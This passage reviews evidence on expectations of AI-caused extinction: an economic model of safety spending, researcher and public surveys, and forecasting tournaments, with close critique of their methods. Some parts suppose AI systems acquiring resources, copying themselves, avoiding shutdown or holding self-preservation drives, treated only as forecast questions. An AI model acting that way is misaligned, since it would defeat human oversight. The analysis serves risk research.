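Markets may also fail to reflect fears of extinction because investors can make so little money from being right. An investor who bets that long-term rates will rise profits only if other investors become frightened while there is still time to spend the money. Someone who expects the world to end could borrow heavily and spend the money now, but lenders limit how much people can borrow, and a person who gives extinction a 10% chance still has, by their own estimate, a 90% chance of having to repay the debt. Many people might also respond to the danger by saving more in case they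 survive, which would push rates down.

### Why societies may spend too little on prevention

Models of the trade-off between growth and risk assume that someone can decide whether to develop AI. But *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) assumes that development will continue and asks how much to spend on making it safer. American agencies value preventing a death at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual output per person. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

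How much to spend also depends on how well the spending works. In Jones's baseline, the risk of extinction over ten years is 1%, and half of that risk is avoidable. Spending an entire year's output would remove half of the avoidable risk. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This result counts only people alive today, and adding one future generation of the same size raises optimal spending to 29.5% of output a year.

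Jones recalculated the best level of spending on reducing extinction risk ten million times with randomly chosen inputs, including a risk of anywhere from 0% to 2%. The best level averaged 8.1% of output, and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. Spending nothing is best when the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it. The 8.1% average assumes that each simulated society knows its own risk, so it isn't quite the best level for a real society, which doesn't. The main weakness is that nobody knows how much a given amount of spending would reduce the risk.

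Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, discussed why real spending might fall short in a May 2026 lecture, the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026). Leigh gave five reasons:

- Future generations have the most to lose from extinction, but they can't vote or pay for protection.
- Every country benefits when one country reduces the risk, so each has a reason to let others pay.
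- Companies earn profits from more powerful technology, while the benefits of safety go largely to other people.
- There is little data on risks of extinction, so governments may underestimate them.
- Voters rarely reward politicians for disasters that didn't happen.

Leigh said that markets reward "gains in the mean" but are worse at "pricing losses in the tail". A company whose AI system makes a million customers slightly more productive can charge all of them. The system might also add a tiny chance of extinction, but if extinction happened, nobody would be alive to sue the company, and its shareholders would lose no more than everyone else.

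The second reason is particularly strong because it holds even for people who care nothing about future generations. In Jones's baseline, spending is worthwhile because those who pay receive all the benefits. A country that paid alone would receive only its share of those benefits. Under the same assumptions, a country that cared only about its own citizens would do best to spend nothing if it made up less than about a quarter of the world economy. Nearly every country is below that threshold, so selfish governments could all spend nothing even though each would be better off if they all agreed to pay.

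The fourth reason is weaker, since scarce data could also lead governments to overestimate a risk. Leigh's better argument, which resembles Weitzman's about fire insurance, is that underestimating the risk is the worse mistake because nobody could learn from it and try again.

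## Surveys of AI researchers and the public

Surveys measure expectations more directly than interest rates do, because people can say how likely they think an extreme outcome is. But the answers depend heavily on who replies and how the question is worded. In one experiment with the public, changing the question's format lowered the median estimate of the risk of human extinction from 5% to less than one in ten million.

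### How AI researchers divide the probability

The research organisation AI Impacts has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) four times since 2016. In October 2023 it invited everyone it could reach who had published in 2022 at six leading venues for AI research. It offered $50 for taking part and described the topic only as the future of AI progress. About 18,500 people had working email addresses, and 2,778 of them (15%) replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research, October 2025) reports the results.

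Respondents to the main question about outcomes had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) will exist at some point. HLMI means unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents divided 100% probability among five kinds of long-run effect on humanity. The table shows the 2,704 answers in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), next to the 2022 means from AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023).

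| Long-run effect of HLMI | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2023 | Mean, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing) | 10% | 23% | 24% |
| On balance good | 25% | 29% | 26% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 21% | 18% |
| On balance bad | 15% | 18% | 17% |
| Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 5% | 9% | 14% |

On average, researchers assigned a total probability of 32% to the two extremes, with about two and a half times as much on the good extreme as on the bad one. Headlines in early 2024, however, focused on the 5% in the bottom row.

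A median of 5% means that the middle respondent gave an extremely bad outcome a 5% chance, not that 5% of researchers expect one. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large answers and nobody can answer below zero. In 2022, 9% of respondents thought an extremely bad outcome at least 50% likely, up from 3% in 2016. Those 9% must have contributed at least 4.5 percentage points of that year's 14% mean, but the median would have been the same if they had all said 10%. The gap is wider for extremely good outcomes, with a median of 10% and a mean of 23%. Because the answers are skewed, the medians for the five outcomes add up to only 75%.

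In 2023, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremes, so the averages don't just reflect a split between confident optimists and confident pessimists. Of all respondents, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least 5% to an extremely bad outcome. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least 5% to an extremely good one. Many researchers therefore hold the first of the four views described at the start, that both extremes are likely enough to matter. The five-box format may have encouraged such answers a little, since people may feel they should put something in every box.

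The median probability that AI researchers gave to an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in both 2022 and 2023, while the median for an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%. In a separate 2019 survey, which Grace and colleagues cite, 524 researchers considered the same five outcomes and gave medians of 20% for extremely good and 2% for extremely bad.

Between 2022 and 2023, the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%, and their aggregate forecast for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047. The 2022 survey covered only two of the six venues in the 2023 survey, but this probably doesn't explain the changes, because researchers from those two venues answered much like the others in 2023.

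AI Impacts also ran the survey in 2024. In a 2025 *FAQ* on its methods, it promised to publish the results soon, but they don't seem to have appeared. The 2023 answers are now more than three years old, and respondents gave them within a year of ChatGPT's release.

### The same disaster in four wordings

Each respondent in 2023 also answered one of three questions about extinction, which AI Impacts assigned at random. The table compares the answers with those for the "extremely bad" outcome.

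| What respondents gave a probability for | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad outcome, as one of five possible effects of HLMI | 5% | 9% |
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or such disempowerment | 10% | 19% |

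Grace and colleagues describe the answers as mostly consistent, which is fair for the medians, but the means differ a good deal. On average, respondents gave an extremely bad outcome 9% when they had to divide 100% among five possibilities, but the same people gave 14% to 19% when they were asked only about extinction or disempowerment. Dividing 100% makes people notice that a higher number for disaster leaves less for the other outcomes.

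The last row also conflicts with the second. Extinction from losing control of AI is one kind of extinction from AI advances, so it can't be the more likely of the two. Yet respondents who saw the narrower question gave higher answers, probably because naming a cause made the disaster easier to imagine.

Wording mattered even more for questions about timing. When AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, their combined forecast reached 50% in 2047. For others, who were asked about every occupation instead, it reached 50% only in 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they are 69 years apart, and Grace and colleagues say they don't know why. This gap is a reason for caution about quoting one ESPAI figure as what researchers believe.

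It is also unclear how much of the 5% refers to extinction. AI Impacts included disempowerment in the question to cover any outcome that would effectively end humanity's control of its future, and it acknowledges that many respondents may have had something other than extinction in mind. Reports that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity therefore describe a narrower outcome than the question did.

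### Objections to asking at all

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take the survey in 2023 but declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them were written from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that HLMI will exist, which not every researcher believes, and Dietterich thought that almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen.

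Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. In its FAQ, AI Impacts adds that people have often claimed nobody who works in AI is worried, and that the survey's answers disprove this. It also argues that governments act on guesses about the future whenever they decide how strictly to regulate a technology, so it is better for the guesses of well-informed people to be public.

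Dietterich is right that the question with five outcomes assumes HLMI will exist, so a researcher who doubts that it ever will would put the overall risk lower. But the three extinction questions don't make that assumption, and researchers gave higher answers to them.

Dietterich also doubts that respondents analyze the questions carefully before they answer. This objection is harder to rebut, because half of them finished the whole survey in about 16 minutes or less. AI Impacts itself recommends treating the numbers as rough estimates that need more thorough study. The numbers are good evidence of what researchers think but much weaker evidence of the size of the risk.

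Some critics suspect that AI Impacts' surveys are biased towards alarm because it has received money from Open Philanthropy and other funders that worry about existential risk. AI Impacts replies that it has little reason to please anyone because it finds funding easily, and that it spends much of the money on paying respondents, which should make the sample less biased.

### Whether worried researchers were more likely to reply

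About 85% of the researchers invited to take the survey didn't reply. Roughly 1,560 respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. They make up 58% of those who answered but only about 8% of those invited, and that 8% is a minimum that holds whatever the non-respondents think. This shows that the worry extends well beyond a few famous names, but concluding that most AI researchers share it requires assuming that the people who replied resemble those who didn't.

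AI Impacts gives several reasons to believe that concern about AI risk had little effect on who responded. The invitation didn't mention risk, and 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have quit because the questions about extinction annoyed them. Only 10% said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The best evidence is that respondents who had given the subject little or no thought, and so are unlikely to have joined out of concern about it, gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, the same as the whole group.

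The organisers also looked up public information about 589 people who hadn't replied. Women, people working in industry and highly cited researchers were less likely to take part. Being highly cited made little difference to the answers. Of respondents with more than 10,000 citations, 56% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

None of these checks can detect people who stay away because they dislike the whole subject, as Dietterich did. When AI Impacts asked non-respondents in 2024 why they had not taken part, only 12 answered, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent the consequences they expected such research to have. The choice of venues also matters. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out to Scientific American that the survey left out the main conferences on AI and ethics, where researchers may be more concerned about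 present harms.

### A likely disaster and a greatest worry

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports a larger survey that seems at first to contradict ESPAI. In June and July 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) wrote to almost 100,000 researchers who had recently published AI papers, and it analysed 4,260 completed responses. Respondents answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words. Of the 3,718 answers the team categorised, only 3.4% mentioned existential risk, fewer than mentioned malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%), the effect on jobs (7.1%) or hype (5.1%).

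O'Donovan and colleagues criticise ESPAI for treating researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. They argue that asking for probabilities hides how diverse and uncertain researchers' views are, and they conclude that most researchers see AI as a normal technology, in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense.

Both results can be true because the questions are different. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance may still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. When ESPAI asked how much concern various problems deserve over the next thirty years, 86% of respondents said that the spread of false information deserves substantial or extreme concern. An AI catastrophe caused by badly set goals ranked seventh of eleven scenarios by the share of respondents who chose "extreme concern". In response to another ESPAI question, 55% of researchers attributed people's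 concerns about future AI risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

The 3.4% also depends on how the UCL team drew its categories. The team separately counted worries about alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety problems (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). An answer could fall into up to three categories, so the combined share for all five is at most 12%. That upper limit is still a small minority, but it is more than three times the figure the team emphasises.

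The UCL sample is larger than ESPAI's, but it isn't clearly more representative. The team offered no payment and analysed responses from 4.3% of the people it invited. About half of the respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable, and a quarter disagreed. Those who agreed were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry, but only about 5% of them did.

The UCL survey shows that extinction isn't the first thing most researchers think of, which is useful to know when a few prominent people dominate the public debate. It doesn't show that researchers consider extinction very unlikely, because it had no question about likelihood. Someone who expects AI to be a normal technology and someone who sees a 5% chance of catastrophe could both have answered "misinformation". ESPAI can't show that researchers want catastrophic risk prioritized over other problems.

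### Familiarity with the arguments

Researchers may disagree partly because many of them don't know the arguments for catastrophic risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. About two-thirds were academics and 9% worked on AI safety. The survey defined AGI as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

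Only 21% of respondents said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, although it is the second step in the standard argument about loss of control. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. People who knew the safety literature better tended to worry more. Among respondents familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves), 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

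There is only weak evidence for Field's suggestion that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. The correlation could also arise because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety.

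Field's survey also tested whether a short text would change respondents' opinions. Respondents read one of four texts, three of which warned about dangers from AI or other technologies, and then rated the same statements again. Their opinions barely changed, which suggests that a short explanation would not be enough to resolve the disagreement. The test can't rule out that education matters, because only 87 people reached this stage and a few minutes of reading is a weak substitute for knowing a literature.

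Field found two clusters of opinion. Some people think of AI as a tool that its users can control, while others think of future AI as an agent with drives of its own, such as self-preservation. These views correspond to two of the comparisons discussed earlier, with useful inventions and with a more capable species.

Some answers were more mixed than the two clusters suggest. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, because a risk can be overstated and still deserve concern.

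### Asking people who work on the risk

People who work on existential risk professionally give much higher estimates. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in that field, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ranged from 14% to 50%, and all the answers from 5% to 95%.

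The closest ESPAI question, about the next 100 years, had a median answer of 5% and a mean of 14%. It covered only AI, while the summit's question covered every cause of extinction, including nuclear war. Respondents at the summit also disagreed about what counts as disempowerment. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad.

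Selection could explain much of the gap. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 researchers put the risk at 30% and the rest put it at 3%, for an average of a little over 4%. If the more worried researchers are 20 times as likely to go into AI safety, they will make up just over half of that field, and its average will be about 17%, without anyone changing their mind. Inviting only the field's leaders to a meeting adds a second round of selection, and publishing only the answers of those who consent adds a third.

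The safety leaders could still be right despite this selection effect, since people who study a danger full-time may well understand it better than those who work on image recognition. In ESPAI, respondents who had thought a lot about the subject had a median of 9% for extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5% for those who had thought about it little. But selection affects this comparison too, because people who are already concerned think more about the subject. To separate this from the effect of thinking on concern, researchers would have to follow a group of people from before they encountered the arguments, or pay a random sample to study the arguments for much longer than Field's respondents did.

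### What the public says

The probabilities given by people without technical training depend even more on the format of the question. The organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting competition, showed this in a side experiment with college graduates. When they asked for the risk of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. They showed another group examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". That group's median was less than 1 in 10 million. Grace and colleagues describe the difference as nearly six orders of magnitude.

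The first answer makes extinction about 15,000 times as likely as death by lightning, while the second makes it less than a thirtieth as likely. Asking for a percentage encourages people to choose a whole number between 0 and 100, so even a low answer such as 1% is high for a rare disaster. The "1 in X" format makes it easy to give a much smaller probability by adding zeros, and examples of rare events may lower the answer further. The experiment changed the format and the examples at the same time, so it can't show which mattered more. It also can't show which answer is closer to what people believe, and many of them probably had no particular number in mind until they were asked.

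If AI researchers react in the same way, ESPAI's 5% could mean something far smaller. AI Impacts thinks this is unlikely, arguing that someone who means 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. But the college graduates who answered in percentages also had a median of 5%, which weakens this argument. A better argument is that researchers regularly work with small numbers, and that those who have thought most about AI risk give similar or higher estimates. AI Impacts also notes that it knows of only one experiment that found such a large effect. It could test the question by asking half of its next respondents for odds.

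Most opinion polls offer phrases instead of numerical probabilities, which makes the answers hard to interpret. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 44% of respondents thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would cause the end of the human race. The poll set no time limit, and "somewhat likely" might mean 10% to one person and 60% to another. In the same poll, 70% said the same of nuclear war, and AI ranked seventh of nine possible causes, behind an asteroid impact.

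In the same year, the research group Rethink Priorities asked about specific periods and found that 66% of respondents considered extinction caused by AI "not at all likely" within ten years, and 46% within the next 50 years. When it asked people to choose the most likely cause of human extinction from a list, only 4% chose AI, while 42% chose nuclear war. The 44% and the 4% are compatible because people can consider several disasters likely but choose only one as the most likely. The ESPAI and UCL results are compatible for much the same reason.

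These polls are now old, and changes in opinion since then are hard to measure. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) reviewed research on public attitudes, mostly from the United States and Britain, and found few high-quality studies that track the same questions over time. When two polls use different wording, their results may differ even if opinion hasn't changed. Overall, the review found that feelings about AI are mixed and lean somewhat towards concern. People in China and India are often more optimistic than people in Western countries, so even a good American poll is a poor guide to world opinion.

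Surveys suggest that AI researchers and the public disagree more about the good outcomes of AI than about the bad ones. O'Donovan and colleagues compared their survey of researchers with a 2023 survey of the public by Britain's Office for National Statistics. The three harms that both groups picked most often from a list were disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. But 36% of the British public didn't believe that AI would have a positive effect on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of the researchers. Although the researchers came from many countries, those in Britain gave broadly similar answers.

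O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a survey by Luye Bao and colleagues, which grouped people by their combined views of AI's risks and benefits. Among 2,352 AI scientists, 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. Sceptics of AI made up 25% of the public and 10% of the scientists. The questions concerned AI's general effects on society, not extinction or utopia, but the pattern resembles that in ESPAI, where most researchers gave some weight to both extremes.

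## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

Half of the researchers who finished the 2023 ESPAI survey spent about 16 minutes or less on it. A forecasting tournament asks people to spend weeks or months on similar questions, explain their answers and argue with people who disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the best-known tournament about extreme outcomes, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), from June to October 2022. In 2025 it set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of experts who answer new questions every month.

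### How the XPT worked

Slightly more than half of the 169 participants were superforecasters. The rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, other specific threats or existential risk in general. In a summary written with the institute, Hadshar describes four stages in which participants made their own forecasts and refined them in teams. Each team also wrote up the main arguments for high and low estimates.

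Accuracy is difficult to reward when nobody will know the answer until 2100, and a correct prediction of extinction could never be rewarded. For dates after 2030, the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those whose predictions of the others' forecasts were closest earned the highest scores. The organisers also gave prizes for good explanations, to encourage participants to persuade each other.

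Reciprocal scoring gives people a reason to understand views they reject, but someone can also score well by knowing what a mistaken group believes. Hadshar reports some evidence that people who score well make more accurate short-range forecasts. It is unknown whether they are also better at forecasting the distant future.

The experts were not a random sample. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many members of that movement worry about existential risk. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and those who stayed through the months of debate may have held views that were unusual among experts.

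### What the two groups predicted

The tournament defined a global catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000. About 30 AI experts and 88 superforecasters answered the questions about AI.

| Median probability | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes a global catastrophe: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
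| AI causes a global catastrophe: AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI causes extinction: AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median probability of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters' by 2100 and 200 times theirs by 2030. Comparing only the 2100 figures therefore understates how much the two groups disagreed about the near future.

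Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 (4%) nearly twice as likely as one caused by AI, but they thought extinction from AI about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear war (0.074%). Dividing the median forecast for extinction by the median for catastrophe suggests that roughly 18% of AI catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with 2% of nuclear ones. The medians for different questions can come from different people, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that even the superforecasters, the more sceptical group, thought an AI catastrophe unusually likely to end in extinction. Some participants argued against this on the grounds that millions of people live in very remote places and an AI would have little reason to go to the trouble of killing them.

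After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. They defined it as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that transforms the world just as profoundly. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. For extinction by 2200, the medians were 3% and 7%. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' before AGI was assumed, six times afterwards, and little more than twice when the period was extended to 2200. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about when extinction might happen. The follow-up question was not limited to extinction caused by AI, so some of the increase may reflect other dangers.

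Despite the superforecasters' low probabilities, both groups gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the various risks.

It is hard to say which group deserves more trust. The fifth of superforecasters who did best at reciprocal scoring gave a median probability of 0.088% for human extinction from AI by 2100, and the top fifth of AI experts gave 0.24%, both well below their groups' medians. But that fifth of the AI experts was only five people. Superforecasters did better at reciprocal scoring mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members often discuss forecasts. The two groups were also about equally accurate on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential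 Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

### Eleven orders of magnitude

Differences within each group were far larger than the difference between the groups' medians. In the individual forecasts the institute published, the superforecasters' highest probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times their lowest, excluding answers of exactly zero. Apart from two very low answers, the AI experts' forecasts ranged from about 1 in 1,000 to near certainty. Their forecasts for 2030 varied even more, by a factor of about 10 billion. The 15 general experts on existential risk agreed the most, but even their answers for 2100 varied by a factor of ten or more.

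A median hides nearly all of this. The median would have been the same whether every superforecaster who answered well below 0.38% had said 0.1% or one in a trillion. High answers barely affect it either, as with ESPAI, but a single answer of 50% adds 0.57 percentage points to the mean of 88 answers, which is more than the median itself.

The logarithmic scale can also exaggerate the practical importance of the disagreement. Raising one superforecaster's answer from one in a trillion to one in a thousand crosses nine orders of magnitude but adds only about 0.001 percentage points to the group's mean. The gap between answers of 0.1% and 50% covers fewer than three orders of magnitude but matters far more to a decision about precautions.

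The smallest answers also may not be precise beliefs. Checking whether someone's one-in-a-million forecasts are calibrated would take millions of comparable forecasts. A participant who says one in a million and another who says one in a billion may both mean that extinction is practically impossible, especially since the public's answers depended strongly on whether the question asked for percentages or odds. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, said that researchers do not yet know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the tournament's numbers could be too high or too low.

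As with the published p(doom) estimates, a wide range of answers does not mean anyone in the group has a fat-tailed view. A chart of all the answers has a long tail, but it plots probabilities, not numbers of deaths. The XPT shows only a little about the shape of one person's expectations, because its questions covered just two sizes of disaster, the death of 10% of humanity and extinction.

### Why debate changed so few minds

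Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither experts nor superforecasters had materially changed the other side's views. Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

Several participants blamed the format in their comments on the institute's announcement. They discussed complicated questions in written threads, often with anonymous teammates. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies and mostly forgetting the original reasoning by then. Another had wanted to set up calls to explore the disagreements in more depth.

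In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more intensive format with 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics. All the worried participants were experts, referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by the wider effective altruism community. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, wrote to each other and held video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31.

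At the start, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 25%, and the sceptics' was 0.10%. By the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Six worried participants had lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had become more attentive to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4.

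Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the result, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he saw no evidence that people would have agreed after 1,000 hours. But the organisers chose participants because they disagreed strongly, so the project can't show how debate would affect people with moderate or unformed views.

The definition of existential catastrophe was also narrow, covering only extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Unlike Carlsmith's definition, it left out a future in which people survive in comfort but permanently lose power to AI. One reader commented that they considered extinction about a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general. A broader definition might have raised both groups' estimates, though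 not necessarily by the same proportion.

### Which disagreements remained

The participants looked for "cruxes" (questions whose answers would change people's minds) that would resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. A typical pair of participants disagreed by 22.7 percentage points, and they expected that learning the answer would reduce the gap to about 21.5 points, a reduction of about 5%.

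The sceptics' answers help to explain why the expected change was so small. They gave such a finding about a 1% chance, and it would raise their probability of catastrophe tenfold, from about 0.1% to 1%. To be consistent, they would have to lower their estimate to about 0.09% if it didn't happen. They therefore expected to learn almost nothing from the question. A question can settle a dispute in practice even when both sides expect it to change little.

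The two groups agreed more than is apparent from their headline numbers. Sceptics gave a 90% chance and worried participants an 88% chance that, by 2100, AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of cognitive work. But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

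When the organisers asked about the next thousand years, the worried group gave a 40% chance of a severely bad outcome from AI and the sceptics gave 30%. Rodriguez concluded that the sceptics were not confident that things would go well and mainly expected trouble to take longer. This is a reasonable reading, but the question both extended the period and counted outcomes less severe than existential catastrophe, such as the loss of half the population or very low well-being. The answers therefore can't show how much of the agreement came from the longer period.

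The groups still disagreed on four questions about this century: how soon AI would far surpass people in every relevant area, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. More general differences in outlook lay behind these disagreements. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group put more weight on such arguments and on the extinctions that followed the spread of humans. These outlooks match the comparisons described above, with earlier technologies and with a more capable species, and no single event before 2030 is likely to decide between them.

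Many sceptics nevertheless found their own estimates alarming. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance.

### Separating uncertainty from disagreement

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP and its first three waves of questions. The panel had 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, also co-wrote the report.

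For quantities such as hours of work, LEAP asks each person for a middle estimate, a lower value that they think the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below, and an upper value that they think it has a 25% chance of exceeding. For example, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, and gave a 75% chance that the share would be at least 9%.

These ranges let Murphy and colleagues separate each expert's uncertainty from disagreement between experts. Suppose one expert thinks the answer is equally likely to be 10% or 30%, and another thinks 30% or 50% equally likely. Each expert's forecast has a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 100, and so do the two experts' averages, 20% and 40%. The combined forecast has a variance of 200, half from uncertainty and half from disagreement. Across all the questions that allowed this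 calculation, uncertainty within experts accounted for 49% of the variation and disagreement between them for 51%.

The spread of experts' middle estimates therefore captures about half of the uncertainty. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, so profession does not explain most of the disagreement.

The even split does not apply to estimates of extinction, for which each person gives a single probability. It also provides little information about the tails of an expert's forecast, because two people could give identical lower, middle and upper values but have very different views about the most extreme 1% of outcomes.

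### A question about votes that looked like one about probabilities

One LEAP question described three scenarios for the end of 2030, with slow, moderate or rapid AI progress. AI is a capable assistant in the slow scenario and can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks in the rapid one. The question asked what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match. The first version of the report wrongly described the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios themselves, with the average expert giving the rapid one a 23% chance.

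That percentage is the share of the panel an expert expects to choose a scenario, which can differ from the probability the expert gives that scenario. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. The average expected share is then 26%. Some panellists may have worked this out, while others gave the probability, as at least one later admitted doing, and nobody can now tell which answers are which.

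Bouchard (2025) raised the problem in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* within days of the report's release. By early December the institute had corrected the report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. A comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* records the same correction there. Connacher Murphy, the report's first author, had defended the design on the grounds that organisers can score forecasts of how the panel will judge progress. This is an advantage, but a second question asking directly for the probability would have avoided the confusion.

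Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario required a lot of progress, including household robots that can load a dishwasher, and that panellists could not choose a scenario with less. Murphy replied that people only had to choose the closest match, and that some panellists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. The three descriptions may still have influenced what people considered normal. Murphy said that LEAP was testing for such effects and would publish more later.

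### Levels of impact by 2040

LEAP panellists also forecast how large AI's effect on society will be in 2040, using a scale devised by the statistician and writer Nate Silver. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Panellists divided 100% among the levels, and the table shows their average answers.

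| AI's impact by 2040 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Level 7 or lower: at most a technology of the decade, such as credit cards | 30% | 34.5% |
| Level 8: a technology of the century, such as electricity | 35% | 34% |
| Level 9: a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| Level 10: comparable to the rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

This is the closest LEAP comes to a full distribution over outcomes, and it has a single peak, at the level of electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor also compare AI to electricity, so the most popular answer fits their view. But experts gave more than a third of the probability to outcomes larger than that.

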